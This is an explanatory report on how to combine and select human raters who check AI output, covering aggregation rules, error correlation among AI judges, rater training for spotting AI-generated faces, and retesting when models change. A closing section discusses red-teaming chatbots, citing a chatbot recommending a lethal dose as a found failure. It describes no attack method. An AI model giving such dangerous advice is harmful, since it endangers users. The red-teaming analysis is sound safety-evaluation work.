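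The specialist rule would also have failed here, because workers often couldn't say what was wrong. When they flagged a Trusted Media Challenge video in which only the sound was fake, they blamed the sound alone 1.2% of the time and the pictures alone 72.1%. The instructions hadn't told workers beforehand to keep their sound on, so some may have watched in silence. A developer who plans to rely on flaw types should first use seeded items to check that raters name the types correctly.

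### When a lone flag is worth acting on

In the example with A and B, 33 of the 204 lone flags are correct and the other 171 are false alarms. Acting on all of them therefore adds about 5.2 false alarms for each additional flaw caught. The any-flag rule is better than requiring agreement if missing a flaw is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

That ratio depends heavily on how common flaws are. If only five of the 1,000 pictures were flawed, each additional flaw caught would bring about 54 false alarms, even with equally good raters. If half the pictures were flawed, it would bring about 0.3. A rule that works on a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items may therefore give reviewers more false alarms than they can handle in ordinary use.

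| Rule | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each rater catches most flaws, and false accusations are costly |
| Any flag, acted on directly | A miss is very costly, and a false alarm costs little, such as a short delay |
| Any flag, then adjudication | Most raters miss the flaw, but someone can verify it once they know where to look |
| Everyone must agree | A flag leads to something hard to reverse, and other checks will catch most of the misses |
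| Specialists' flags only | Tests have shown who catches what, and raters can name the type of flaw |

Different flaws in the same output can need different rules. For the medical summaries, one flag about a wrong dose could be enough to send the summary to an adjudicator, while a complaint about awkward wording might need a majority of raters to agree.

### Learning error rates from the ratings

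These rules need to know how often each rater is right. Seeded items provide that information, but a developer with thousands of ordinary ratings may hope to get it from the ratings themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method goes back and forth between estimating the answers and estimating the raters, as the documentation for Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* sets out. For flawed and sound items, it works as follows:

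1. For each item, take the share of raters who flagged it as a first estimate of the probability that it is flawed.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, calculate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the share of items that are flawed.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example that is easy to restate in terms of flags. Suppose 20% of items are flawed. Three raters have hit rates of 75%, 65% and 90% and false-alarm rates of 40%, 30% and 20%. The first two flag an item and the third passes it.

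- If the item is flawed, the probability of these verdicts, weighted by how common flaws are, is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975.
- If it is sound, the weighted probability is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768.

The probability that the item is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters flagged it.

The same calculation can support a lone flag. If only the third rater flags the item, the probability of a flaw is 19%, but it would be 82% if that rater's false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 20%. A lone flag is convincing when the rater seldom flags sound items, and a high hit rate alone isn't enough.

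The method can also handle bad raters. Someone who flags 90% of items whether or not they are flawed has no effect on the result. A rater who consistently reverses the labels, like some of the people in Gauthier's face study, is informative once the method has estimated their error rates. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters reverse the labels, the method can't determine which group is right.

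### How the method can dismiss a specialist

The method can go badly wrong when only one rater sees a flaw. Suppose S, T and U check 100 pictures. All three flag 10, only S and T flag another 5, only U flags another 15, and nobody flags the other 70. Every flag is correct, and the 15 pictures that only U flags have lighting flaws that S and T can't see.

The method starts by giving each of U's lone flags a one-third chance of being right, because one of the three raters flagged the picture. Step 2 then estimates that U flags 12% of sound pictures, compared with 2% for S and T, so step 3 lowers each lone flag's chance of being right to 10%. On the next pass, U's estimated false-alarm rate rises to 16% and that chance falls to 1%. U is the best of the three raters, having found 25 of the 30 flaws, but now looks the least reliable, and the results miss half the flaws.

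The method assumes that, once you know whether an item is flawed, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help you predict another's. S and T break this assumption because they share a blind spot. The method attributes their agreement to accuracy, and therefore attributes U's disagreement to error.

A developer can prevent this by mixing in seeded items, whose answers are known, and keeping those answers fixed throughout the calculation. If the seeded items include enough lighting flaws and enough pictures without flaws, they will show that U's flags are reliable. Estimating hit rates separately for each type of flaw also helps, but without known answers the estimates for lighting would still favour S and T.

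With small data sets, the usual way of fitting the method also often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. A rater with an estimated false-alarm rate of 0 could then settle any item with one flag. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about each rater, roughly equivalent to eight earlier answers for each true category, 60% of them correct. If there are many ratings, they soon outweigh this assumption.

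### Giving raters several kinds of skill

Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, give raters something closer to a detection profile. In their model, each picture has a position on several scales, which might stand for attributes such as beak shape or colour. Each rater sees a blurred version of that position, gives each scale a personal weight and adds up the result. The rater says yes if the total passes a personal threshold:

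rater says yes if w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … ≥ τ

Here the y values are what the rater perceives, the w values are the weights and τ is the threshold. So two raters can disagree because they pay attention to different things, one sees less clearly, or one needs more evidence. With a single scale, the model reduces to ordinary signal detection. The computer estimates all of these values from yes-or-no answers alone.

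The researchers tested this on 200 pictures of "greebles", invented creatures of two classes that differed in both height and colour. They told some people to look at height and others to look at colour, and had 20 people label each picture. The model wasn't given any information about who had received which instruction, but it found two groups of raters that matched the instructions. It also corrected for a few people who had misunderstood the colour instruction and reversed their answers.

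In a second test, 40 people looked at each of 240 photographs and said whether it showed a duck. Some people accepted only ducks, some also accepted grebes, and others accepted geese as well. The model was right on 75.4% of the photographs and a majority vote on 68.3%. Another model, which gave each rater one level of skill and no personal threshold, was right on only 60.4%, so a statistical model with the wrong assumptions can do worse than counting votes.

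In both tests, people classified pictures rather than looking for errors in AI output. The tests also had far more raters per item than most developers can afford. The model could detect each way of looking at the birds because many people shared it. Welinder and colleagues also found a few people whose answers matched nobody else's, and attributed this to poor work. A lone specialist's answers would also match nobody else's, so a developer should test such people on seeded items before dropping them.

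### How many independent raters there are

Shared blind spots also mean that a panel provides less evidence than its size suggests. For each item, score a rater 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error correlation between two raters, written ρ, is the correlation between their scores. When n raters have equally variable errors and each pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore worth

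effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters with ρ = 0.4 count as 5 / 2.6, or about 1.9 independent raters. Ten count as about 2.2 and 100 as about 2.5. The equivalent number of independent raters never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, however many raters the developer adds.

A and B show why raters' profiles matter when combining ratings. Each misses 40% of all flaws, so if their misses were unrelated across the whole set, both would miss the same 16%. Because their strengths differ, both miss only 7%, and their misses have a correlation of about −0.38. Two raters with A's profile would both miss 25%, a correlation of about +0.38. The any-flag rule would then catch 37.5 flaws instead of 46.5, even though each rater alone still catches 60%.

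Most recent measurements of error correlation come from AI judges, which developers use to rate other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while less than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

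Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and weighting judges by accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers. If nine judges make the same mistake, reweighting them can't change the verdict.

The effective numbers for human annotators were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three data sets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges. This suggests that people's errors overlap less, but the comparison favours people because the "correct" answer to each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so mistakes that most people share weren't counted.

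### An audit of AI juries

If correlated errors are what limit panels, a formula that accounts for the correlation should predict how well panels perform. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on juries made by asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer. On two sets of paired responses, predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points. Correcting for correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

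The corrected formula gives each item its own chance of a right answer. These chances average out to the model's accuracy, and ρ determines how much they vary between items. When ρ is close to 1, the model is almost certain to be right on some items and wrong on the others, so asking again mostly repeats the first answer. One small model's accuracy was 46.3% when asked once, 47.5% when asked three times and 48.2% when asked five times.

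Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same juries' votes, so the formula describes those juries well but might not predict a new jury's results as closely. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Human panels might show a smaller shortfall, since five people are less likely to share the same errors than one person asked five times.

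The effective number is a limited guide to choosing a panel, because independent raters add value only if they also have some skill. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In their study, three leading models from different companies were 92% accurate on average and had an effective number of only 1.4, while eleven models of mixed strength had an effective number of 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three was more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the eleven.

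Majority decisions can also become less reliable even as the average correlation between judges falls. Hossain and colleagues found that this could happen when errors were concentrated in a few judges. A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges had an effective number of only 2.6, but the panel still outperformed each judge alone.

Newer methods are meant to estimate the dependence between raters instead of assuming they are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid counting correlated judges as separate evidence, and *JABER* (2026) estimates shared bias together with the chance that an existing label is wrong. These methods could reduce the weight of S and T's agreement, but they can't recover a flaw that nobody flagged. That is another reason for a developer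 to include seeded items and count how often the whole panel misses one.

### Shared suspicion and a single good source

Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, work together to recognise AI-generated pictures, videos and recordings, a task similar to the one in the video study. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* reports that the community's overall verdict was right 72.3% of the time on 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer. A bot turned the comments from each post's first 12 hours into a score.

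The community mislabelled real posts more often than AI-generated ones. It called 55 of 166 real posts AI-generated (33%) and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated posts (20%). The odds of mislabelling a real post rose by about 16% a month over the year of the study. Adding more people with the same suspicion doesn't cancel out this bias.

Majority verdicts were least accurate in small groups. Counting only comments that gave both a verdict and a reason, the majority was right on just nine of the 20 posts with three such comments. Nine of its 11 mistakes were real posts that it called AI-generated. On the 27 posts with four or more such comments, it was right 85% of the time. The samples are small, and posts that attract more comments may be easier to judge, so this doesn't prove that a fourth opinion fixes the problem. Commenters could also read one another's answers, and the study doesn't measure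 how much this influenced them.

The community also shows how one person's evidence can count for more than one vote. Of the comments that gave reasons, only 3.9% cited provenance, meaning that someone had traced the item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search. Provenance appeared in 20.6% of the bot's short summaries of whole discussions, 5.3 times as often as in the comments. The paper calls this a 4.3-fold amplification because it divides the increase by the original share.

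Part of that rise is arithmetic, because each summary draws on many comments. If six comments each had a 3.9% chance of citing a source, about 21% of such groups would contain at least one that did. But comments about visible details, which appeared in 70.5% of the sample, didn't become more common in the summaries. This suggests that comments about provenance were selected for the summaries, though the bot may have selected them rather than the community. Nearly all the summaries came from posts without a verified answer, so nobody can check whether the ones that cited a source were more accurate.

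A vote would give the person who found the original photograph the same weight as each person who thought the hands looked odd. If the form asks for a link or a marked passage, an adjudicator can check that person's evidence before the others outvote them. The adjudicator has to open the link, because a confident but mistaken claim about a source could sway the whole group as easily as a correct one.

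## Choosing and training a pool of raters

A developer has to decide who should be in the pool as well as how to combine their ratings. Hiring whoever scores highest can fail when one flag is enough, as the example of Raters A and B shows.

Suppose the pool already includes A, who catches 90% of anatomy flaws and 30% of lighting flaws, and the developer can hire one more person. B catches 30% of anatomy flaws and 90% of lighting flaws, while C catches 95% and 45%. If the two types are equally common, C catches more flaws overall than B (70% against 60%), but C is weak on lighting, as A is. If the raters' errors are independent within each type, A and C both miss 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of anatomy flaws and 0.7 × 0.55 = 38.5% of lighting flaws, so together they catch 80.5% of all flaws. A and B together catch 93%, so B is the better addition.

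The answer reverses if the developer acts only when both raters flag a picture. A and C then catch 49.5% of flaws, while A and B catch only 27%. Whether to hire the stronger rater or the more different one therefore depends on whether the developer acts on a flag from only one rater.

### Selecting for coverage

The coverage of a pool is the share of known flaws that at least one member flags. A developer who can act on lone flags, or have an adjudicator check them, can build a pool around it:

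1. Give every candidate the same seeded items, and drop anyone who raises too many false alarms.
2. Start the pool with the candidate who catches the most flaws, counting the harmful ones more heavily.
3. For each remaining candidate, count the flaws they caught that everyone in the pool missed. Add the person with the highest count.
4. Give the enlarged pool fresh items and measure the newcomer's contribution again.
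5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop when the gain on fresh items is less than about twice its standard error, or when the extra flaws aren't worth the extra false alarms.

Counting actual items avoids assuming that raters' errors are independent. If a new rater catches a share g of n flaws that the others all missed, the standard error of that gain is √(g(1 − g)/n).

If the candidates are A, B and C, the developer starts with C, who catches 70% of flaws. Adding A would raise coverage to 80.5% and adding B would raise it to 95.5%, so the developer adds B. Adding A as well would raise coverage by only 2.4 percentage points. Measured on 100 flawed items, that gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it may not be real, and the developer stops. Even a real gain of that size would not justify the extra false alarms. Among the 1,000 pictures in the earlier example, A would catch about one more flaw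 and add about 77 false alarms, if C, like the others, wrongly flags 10% of sound pictures.

Adding the person who increases coverage most at each step doesn't always produce the best pool, but a standard mathematical result guarantees at least 63% of the highest coverage possible for a pool of that size on those items.

The fresh items in step 4 matter because a candidate can get the top score in the search by luck. Suppose the pool misses 15 of 50 seeded flaws, and 20 candidates each have a one-in-three chance of catching any given one of those 15. The average candidate will catch five, but the luckiest will probably catch eight or nine and look like a specialist. On new items with another 15 flaws that the pool misses, that person will catch about five.

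### The case for picking the best

Profiling raters is expensive because, by the earlier calculation, a full test of three types of flaw takes each rater nearly 17 hours. If most apparent specialists scored well by luck, the money might be better spent on finding people who are good at noticing every type of flaw.

There is even a way to find good raters without any known answers. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed that people who agree more with others also tend to be more accurate. If one rater is right with probability p and a colleague with probability q, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

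pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with a colleague who is right 80% of the time on 74% of items, while a rater who is right 60% of the time will agree with that colleague on only 56%. The more accurate rater agrees more often whenever the colleague is right more than half the time. The same holds for average agreement with a whole group, as long as the others are right more often than not.

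Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four data sets. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, and 0.84 both for 90 forecasters of political events and for 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. In these data, good performers made similar judgments while poor performers erred in many different ways, so raters who differed from the others were usually less accurate.

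The two medical tasks are fairly close to looking for flaws in AI output, so their results are a serious argument against hiring people for being unusual. But the formula also shows that this argument fails when colleagues are usually wrong. On lighting flaws, a colleague like A is right only 30% of the time. A second rater like A would agree with this colleague on 58% of those flaws, while B, who catches 90% of them, would agree on only 34%. Kurvers and colleagues found the same limit in their data, where agreement didn't indicate accuracy on cases that most people got wrong.

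An overall agreement score would not reveal the problem either. On the 1,000 pictures, of which 950 are sound, B would agree with A about 79.6% of the time, and a second rater like A would agree with A about 81.4% of the time. B and the second rater are equally accurate, but a developer who ranked people by agreement would put B last. Agreement is an easy way to decide whom to check with seeded items, but it is not a good way to decide whom to drop.

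*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) measured how much selecting people by ability improves accuracy. In a simulation of a passport office's fraud check, 114 students compared each applicant's photograph with four similar faces. The study did not test recognising or correcting AI output. Students who had scored at least one standard deviation above average on three screening tests a week earlier were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for all students. Most of the improvement came from false alarms, which fell from 20.8% to 13.1%, while hits rose only from 74.5% to 78.1%.

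Averaging several people's ratings helped more. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a true match gets a higher rating than a false one. The AUC was 0.873 for one student, 0.941 for the average of three unselected students and 0.963 for the average of three selected ones. Combining selection with averaging therefore improved accuracy further, though averaging more than eight people's ratings added little.

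Balsdon and colleagues also looked for teams whose members complemented each other. They drew 1,000 random teams of three from 54 people and tested whether teams that did better than their members' individual scores predicted would do so again a week later. The correlation between the two tests was 0.26, but it fell to −0.05 when the researchers used d', which removes response bias. The apparently good teams may have combined people who were too ready to see a match with people who were too reluctant.

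That is a reason not to assume that every group of good raters contains hidden specialists. It doesn't rule out selecting raters by profile, because the photographs didn't contain different types of flaw and the researchers chose the teams at random. A developer with a pool like this one should pick the most accurate people and average their ratings.

How much selection helps also depends on how choosy the developer can be. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) gave three face tests to 1,600 Australian police employees, a larger pool than most developers have. Requiring an exceptional score on all three tests left 15 people, while requiring an exceptional average left 54. Among those who came for further testing, the stricter group was right on 73.4% of items in a passport-style search and the broader group on 65.4%. On another test, the stricter group's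 advantage was only about three points.

Balsdon's results also support using test items that resemble the job. The best predictor of students' accuracy on the passport task was their accuracy on the same task a week earlier, with different faces (a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 and 0.46 for the standard face tests). Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super‐recognizers*, expected only modest gains from choosing people by laboratory tests, and found no evidence that high scores carry over directly to operational work.

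### When difference is worth paying for

Picking the best people is the better policy when most raters catch most flaws, the flaws are similar, or the developer averages the ratings. It is also safer when tests are too short to show who catches what. Large gaps in ability are a particular problem for votes. According to *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, combining people of very unequal accuracy does worse than relying on the best of them. In another medical study, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance*, a simple vote was right 78.2% of the time, and choosing and weighting the top performers raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

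Selecting raters for difference is better when the best raters miss an important type of flaw, the newcomer catches it again on fresh items, and someone can verify or act on a flag raised by only one rater. A developer can still set a minimum standard, but should apply it to false alarms or to the newcomer's speciality, since a minimum of 65% on all flaws would exclude B.

A theorem published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004 is often cited in favour of diverse groups, under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It describes people who take turns improving a solution until all of them are stuck. Under its assumptions, a random group drawn from a large enough population beats an equally large group of the best individuals, because the best are so alike that they get stuck in the same place. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this follows almost trivially from the assumptions,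 one of which is that somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution. The theorem also fits raters poorly, because its problem-solvers never make an answer worse, whereas an extra rater can add false alarms. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012) simulated group decisions and found that changes that made groups more diverse also made their members less accurate, so the benefit of diversity usually has to be weighed against the loss of accuracy.

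### Two kinds of face expert

People can reach similar accuracy in very different ways. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) compared super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for recognising faces, with forensic examiners, who learn to compare faces for police and courts. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They did not have to recognise AI output or find errors in it, but few studies compare two kinds of expert so closely.

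The main test came from a European network of forensic institutes and had 20 difficult pairs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Participants rated each pair from −5 (different) to 5 (same), with 0 for inconclusive. The average AUC was 91.0% for the 16 examiners, 88.0% for the 37 super-recognisers and 76.2% for the 106 novices. The difference between examiners and super-recognisers was not statistically significant.

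The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, and the super-recognisers reported 1.1 hours. In a separate test, super-recognisers did very well after seeing the faces for two seconds. Examiners did better than students only when they had 30 seconds to look, which fits their training in comparing faces feature by feature.

The two groups also made different mistakes. Super-recognisers tended to answer "same person", and 31.8% of their errors came from confidently declaring that two different people were the same. The examiners made no errors of that kind. They answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the super-recognisers, and did so more often on the pairs that super-recognisers were likely to get wrong.

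Examiners and super-recognisers differed mostly in speed, confidence and response bias. They tended to agree on which pairs looked more alike, so the results don't show that each group could see something the other couldn't. Averaging the judgments of two or three experts raised accuracy to about the level of whole forensic laboratories (97.4%), whether the experts were examiners, super-recognisers or a mix of both.

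Averaging people's judgments with those of face-recognition software produced the largest gains. For photographs of different people, the pairs that humans rated least alike tended to be the ones the software rated most alike, with an average correlation of −0.19. But there were only seven pairs of different people, so one or two unusual pairs could have had a large effect. The finding needs to be repeated with more faces.

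Towler and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of expert in sequence. Super-recognisers, who work quickly and rarely miss a match, would search long lists, and examiners would check what they found. This is the any-flag rule followed by adjudication. They didn't test the sequence, but it is a sensible way to use people who differ in speed and caution. A developer could similarly have fast raters who flag readily do the first review, and slow raters who can explain their decisions do the second.

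### Demographic diversity and diverse detection

Recruiting people of different ages, genders and ethnicities does not ensure a variety of detection profiles. Thirty people from thirty backgrounds could all overlook the same wrong dose. Detection profiles can also differ among people who share a background. Background is more likely to matter when recognising a harm takes cultural knowledge, as with an insult familiar only in one community.

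In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied such harms with a data set called DIVE. They recruited people from all 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. After they removed people who failed attention checks, 637 raters remained. Each judged roughly 50 of 1,000 images, shown with the prompts that had produced them, and each image received about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful the image was to them and how harmful others would find it. They could also answer "unsure" and explain their scores.

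The 1,000 images came from a public contest to make image generators produce something unsafe. Of these, 450 concerned bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. Five "policy raters", trained in safety guidelines, had already judged each one. The researchers compared the DIVE ratings with the policy raters' majority judgment and with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma.

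The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all missed many images about bias that the diverse raters considered harmful. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed relatively fewer explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did relatively well only on explicit ones. All three passed the same 307 bias images, 68% of that category, compared with 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones.

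The researchers favoured images that most policy raters had judged safe, which exaggerates the policy raters' failures. Each image already had six verdicts, five from policy raters and one from the contestant, who had always called it unsafe. The researchers gave priority to images on which the six verdicts split evenly, meaning that three of the five policy raters had said "safe", and then to images that four of the five had passed. The policy raters' miss rate would probably be lower on ordinary images. The classifiers' misses are better evidence of a blind spot, because the researchers did not use the classifiers' verdicts to select images.

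The differences between demographic groups were small. If you pick one Black and one White rater at random, the chance that the Black rater gives the higher score for personal harm is 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance is 55% for a woman compared with a man, and 50.3% for a rater from the youngest generation compared with one from the oldest. A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular image.

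Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the other panel passed. But each ethnic group had only about six ratings per image, so repeated draws of five mostly picked the same people. Some of these differences may therefore reflect individual raters rather than their ethnic group. A useful comparison would be the number of images that a random fifth of the raters would flag and the rest would pass.

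Some of the disagreement is about values. The differences between groups were smaller when people estimated the harm to others. The figure for Black and White raters fell from 57% to 53%, and the figure for women and men fell from 55% to 52%. Someone who didn't notice an insult would see no harm to anybody, so the smaller gap suggests that some people recognised that an image could hurt others but weren't hurt by it themselves. The remaining difference could come from knowledge, values or different uses of the scale.

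Rastogi and colleagues can't separate the effect of cultural experience from that of training in the guidelines either, because they have no demographic information about the policy raters. A developer could make progress by having raters exchange evidence, as with the medical summaries. More skilled raters would help catch insults that people had missed, but wouldn't resolve disagreements about what counts as harm.

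For harms that depend on culture, it makes sense to recruit widely and then test individuals, because someone who understands a particular insult is useful whatever group they belong to. Software isn't yet an obvious substitute for human raters. In one study, a small AI model was asked to rate images as a member of each group would, and its scores had an average correlation of only 0.23 with that group's real ratings.

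### What training can add

A gap in coverage can be filled by training existing raters as well as by hiring new ones. The experiments below all trained people to recognise AI-generated faces, so they are only indirect evidence about training people to find errors.

Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of training. The trainees saw six faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or hair that met the face strangely, and then practised on ten faces with feedback. Other people took the test without training. All the generated faces came from StyleGAN3, a 2021 image generator.

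| Group | Hit rate without training | Hit rate with training | d' without training | d' with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |

Untrained participants of ordinary ability did worse than chance because they so often took generated faces for real ones. Training brought them up to about chance, and took super-recognisers from chance to modestly above it. It also made both groups more likely to call any face artificial, so the rise in hit rates overstates how much they learned. A second version removed that bias by having people choose the artificial face from a pair. Untrained super-recognisers were right 54% of the time and trained ones 64%, compared with 42% and 48% for participants of ordinary ability.

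Gray and colleagues reasoned that if super-recognisers succeed by spotting artifacts, a lesson about artifacts should help them less than it helps other people. It didn't help them significantly less, so the researchers conclude that super-recognisers use other cues. If so, selecting super-recognisers and training raters would each help. But the conclusion rests partly on not finding a significant difference between the two groups' gains, and the super-recognisers' gain was larger.

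A team at the Australian National University trained 45 people to spot AI-generated faces by overall impression instead of by looking for faults, and all of them improved (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026, *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*). According to the team's own account in *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues), participants rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They were told which faces were artificial, but had to work out for themselves how the six qualities differed between real and generated faces. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, attractive and well proportioned, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

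Before and after training, people saw three unfamiliar faces and had to pick the artificial one. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%. On the usual assumptions, d' rose from about 0.2 to about 1.65. Their confidence also began to reflect whether they were right. The result held online and in a Canadian laboratory.

This gain is much larger than Gray's, with the same generator, but the Australian training took about an hour and provided far more labelled examples. A control study, in which people took the test twice, showed that the improvement didn't come from practice with the test. It didn't show whether the six qualities were responsible, because seeing 100 labelled faces might have helped by itself. An experiment could test this by giving one group the same labelled faces without asking for the ratings.

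Some people may also be easier to train. Gauthier reports that people with stronger object recognition learned the right labels for difficult faces faster during a test, even without feedback. A developer could use a short practice session to see who improves, and train those people further.

### When everyone learns the same cue

Training can raise every rater's score and still make the pool worse at catching flaws. Suppose five raters each catch 60% of AI-generated pictures, with independent errors. At least one of them will flag 99% of the pictures, and a majority will flag 68%. They are then trained to spot a cue that appears in 80% of such pictures, and all five come to rely on it completely. Each rater now catches 80%, and so does the majority. But the share flagged by at least one rater falls from 99% to 80%, because all five miss the same pictures. If the cue appears in only 20% of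 the next generator's pictures, all three rates fall to 20%.

Real raters wouldn't become this uniform. Shared cues also have a benefit, because under the any-flag rule five people who make the same mistakes raise fewer false alarms than five who make different ones. Some differences may survive training, since in Gray's results the images that became easier for super-recognisers were not always the ones that became easier for others. But with about 60 people judging each image, the change in accuracy on a single image has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so some of that mismatch is due to chance.

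Cues based on faults in an image stop working soonest. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove the faults. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel adds that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws.

Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may stay useful longer, because generators learn from many faces and tend towards the average. This is plausible but untested. They trained and tested people only on StyleGAN3, and they don't yet know how long the skill lasts or whether it transfers to other generators. Someone using a newer generator can also ask for a crooked nose or an unusual expression. A rater who has learned that distinctive faces are human would have a reason to trust that fake.

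A developer can get most of the benefit of training without teaching every rater to spot flaws in the same way. All raters need the same instructions about what counts as a flaw, but some can practise on doses and others on omitted warnings. Leaving a few good raters untrained also helps to keep other cues in use. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a plan to learn how the people best at detecting AI faces do it and whether others can learn their strategies. Even if others can, a developer should still measure coverage and error correlation before and after the training, because average accuracy alone would not reveal a loss of variety in what raters notice.

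### Retesting when the model changes

A new model can make a rater's old test scores badly misleading. Russell's Annotator 3 went from catching nearly every machine-written article to catching about one in six when the articles came from o1-Pro. A test with ten flaws is enough to detect a drop that large. A rater who still catches 90% of a type of flaw will catch five or fewer of the ten less than once in 500 tests, while a rater who now catches one in six will catch six or more about once in 400.

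A smaller decline is harder to detect. If a rater's hit rate falls from 90% to 70% between two tests with 20 flawed items each, the measured drop will have a standard error of 12 percentage points. Pooling the results of ten raters who judged different items reduces that error to about four points, so the developer can tell that the pool has declined before knowing which raters have.

| When | What to test | What to do |
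|---|---|---|
| Before raters start on a new model's output | Ten flawed items of each type and 30 sound ones, all from the new model | Stop relying on a rater for any type where their hit rate has collapsed |
| During the first month | A full test, with any new types of flaw that adjudicators have found | Update the profiles and repeat the selection for coverage |
| Every week | A few seeded items in each rater's ordinary work | Pool the results and look for a gradual decline |
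| After training | Items from the current model and from one not used in the training | Compare hit rates, false alarms, coverage and error correlation |
| Every six months, if there has been no release | A full test with new items | Check whether the raters themselves have changed |

For error detection, the first test has to use planted mistakes, because nobody yet knows which mistakes the new model tends to make. The developer can replace the planted mistakes with real ones as adjudicators confirm them. A small update to the model or its instructions needs at least the short test, since such an update can change the style of the output as much as a new version does.

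The retest should include candidates the developer previously rejected, because a new model can reverse the ranking. Annotator 3 did better than Annotator 2 on the Claude articles but worse on o1-Pro's.

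## Red-teaming with people who find different failures

When raters judge the same output, their verdicts can conflict, so the developer needs a rule for combining them. In red-teaming, the developer can instead collect every failure that at least one red-teamer found. If one of 20 red-teamers gets a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, the failure is real even though the other 19 didn't find it.

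Red-teaming also follows the any-flag rule, but false alarms are usually less of a problem because the developer can read the conversation or run the input again. Two people who each find 10 failures will together find between 10 and 20 different ones, depending on how many they have in common.

### Provoking a failure and recognising it

A red-teamer has to provoke a failure and recognise it. Suppose X provokes 60% of a system's failures but recognises only half of those, so X reports 30%. Y provokes 35% and recognises 90% of those, so Y reports 31.5%. Judged only by their reports, they look about equally good. If Y also reads X's conversations, and the two overlook failures independently, they both miss only 5% of the failures X provoked. X's conversations then yield 57% of the system's failures instead of 30%.

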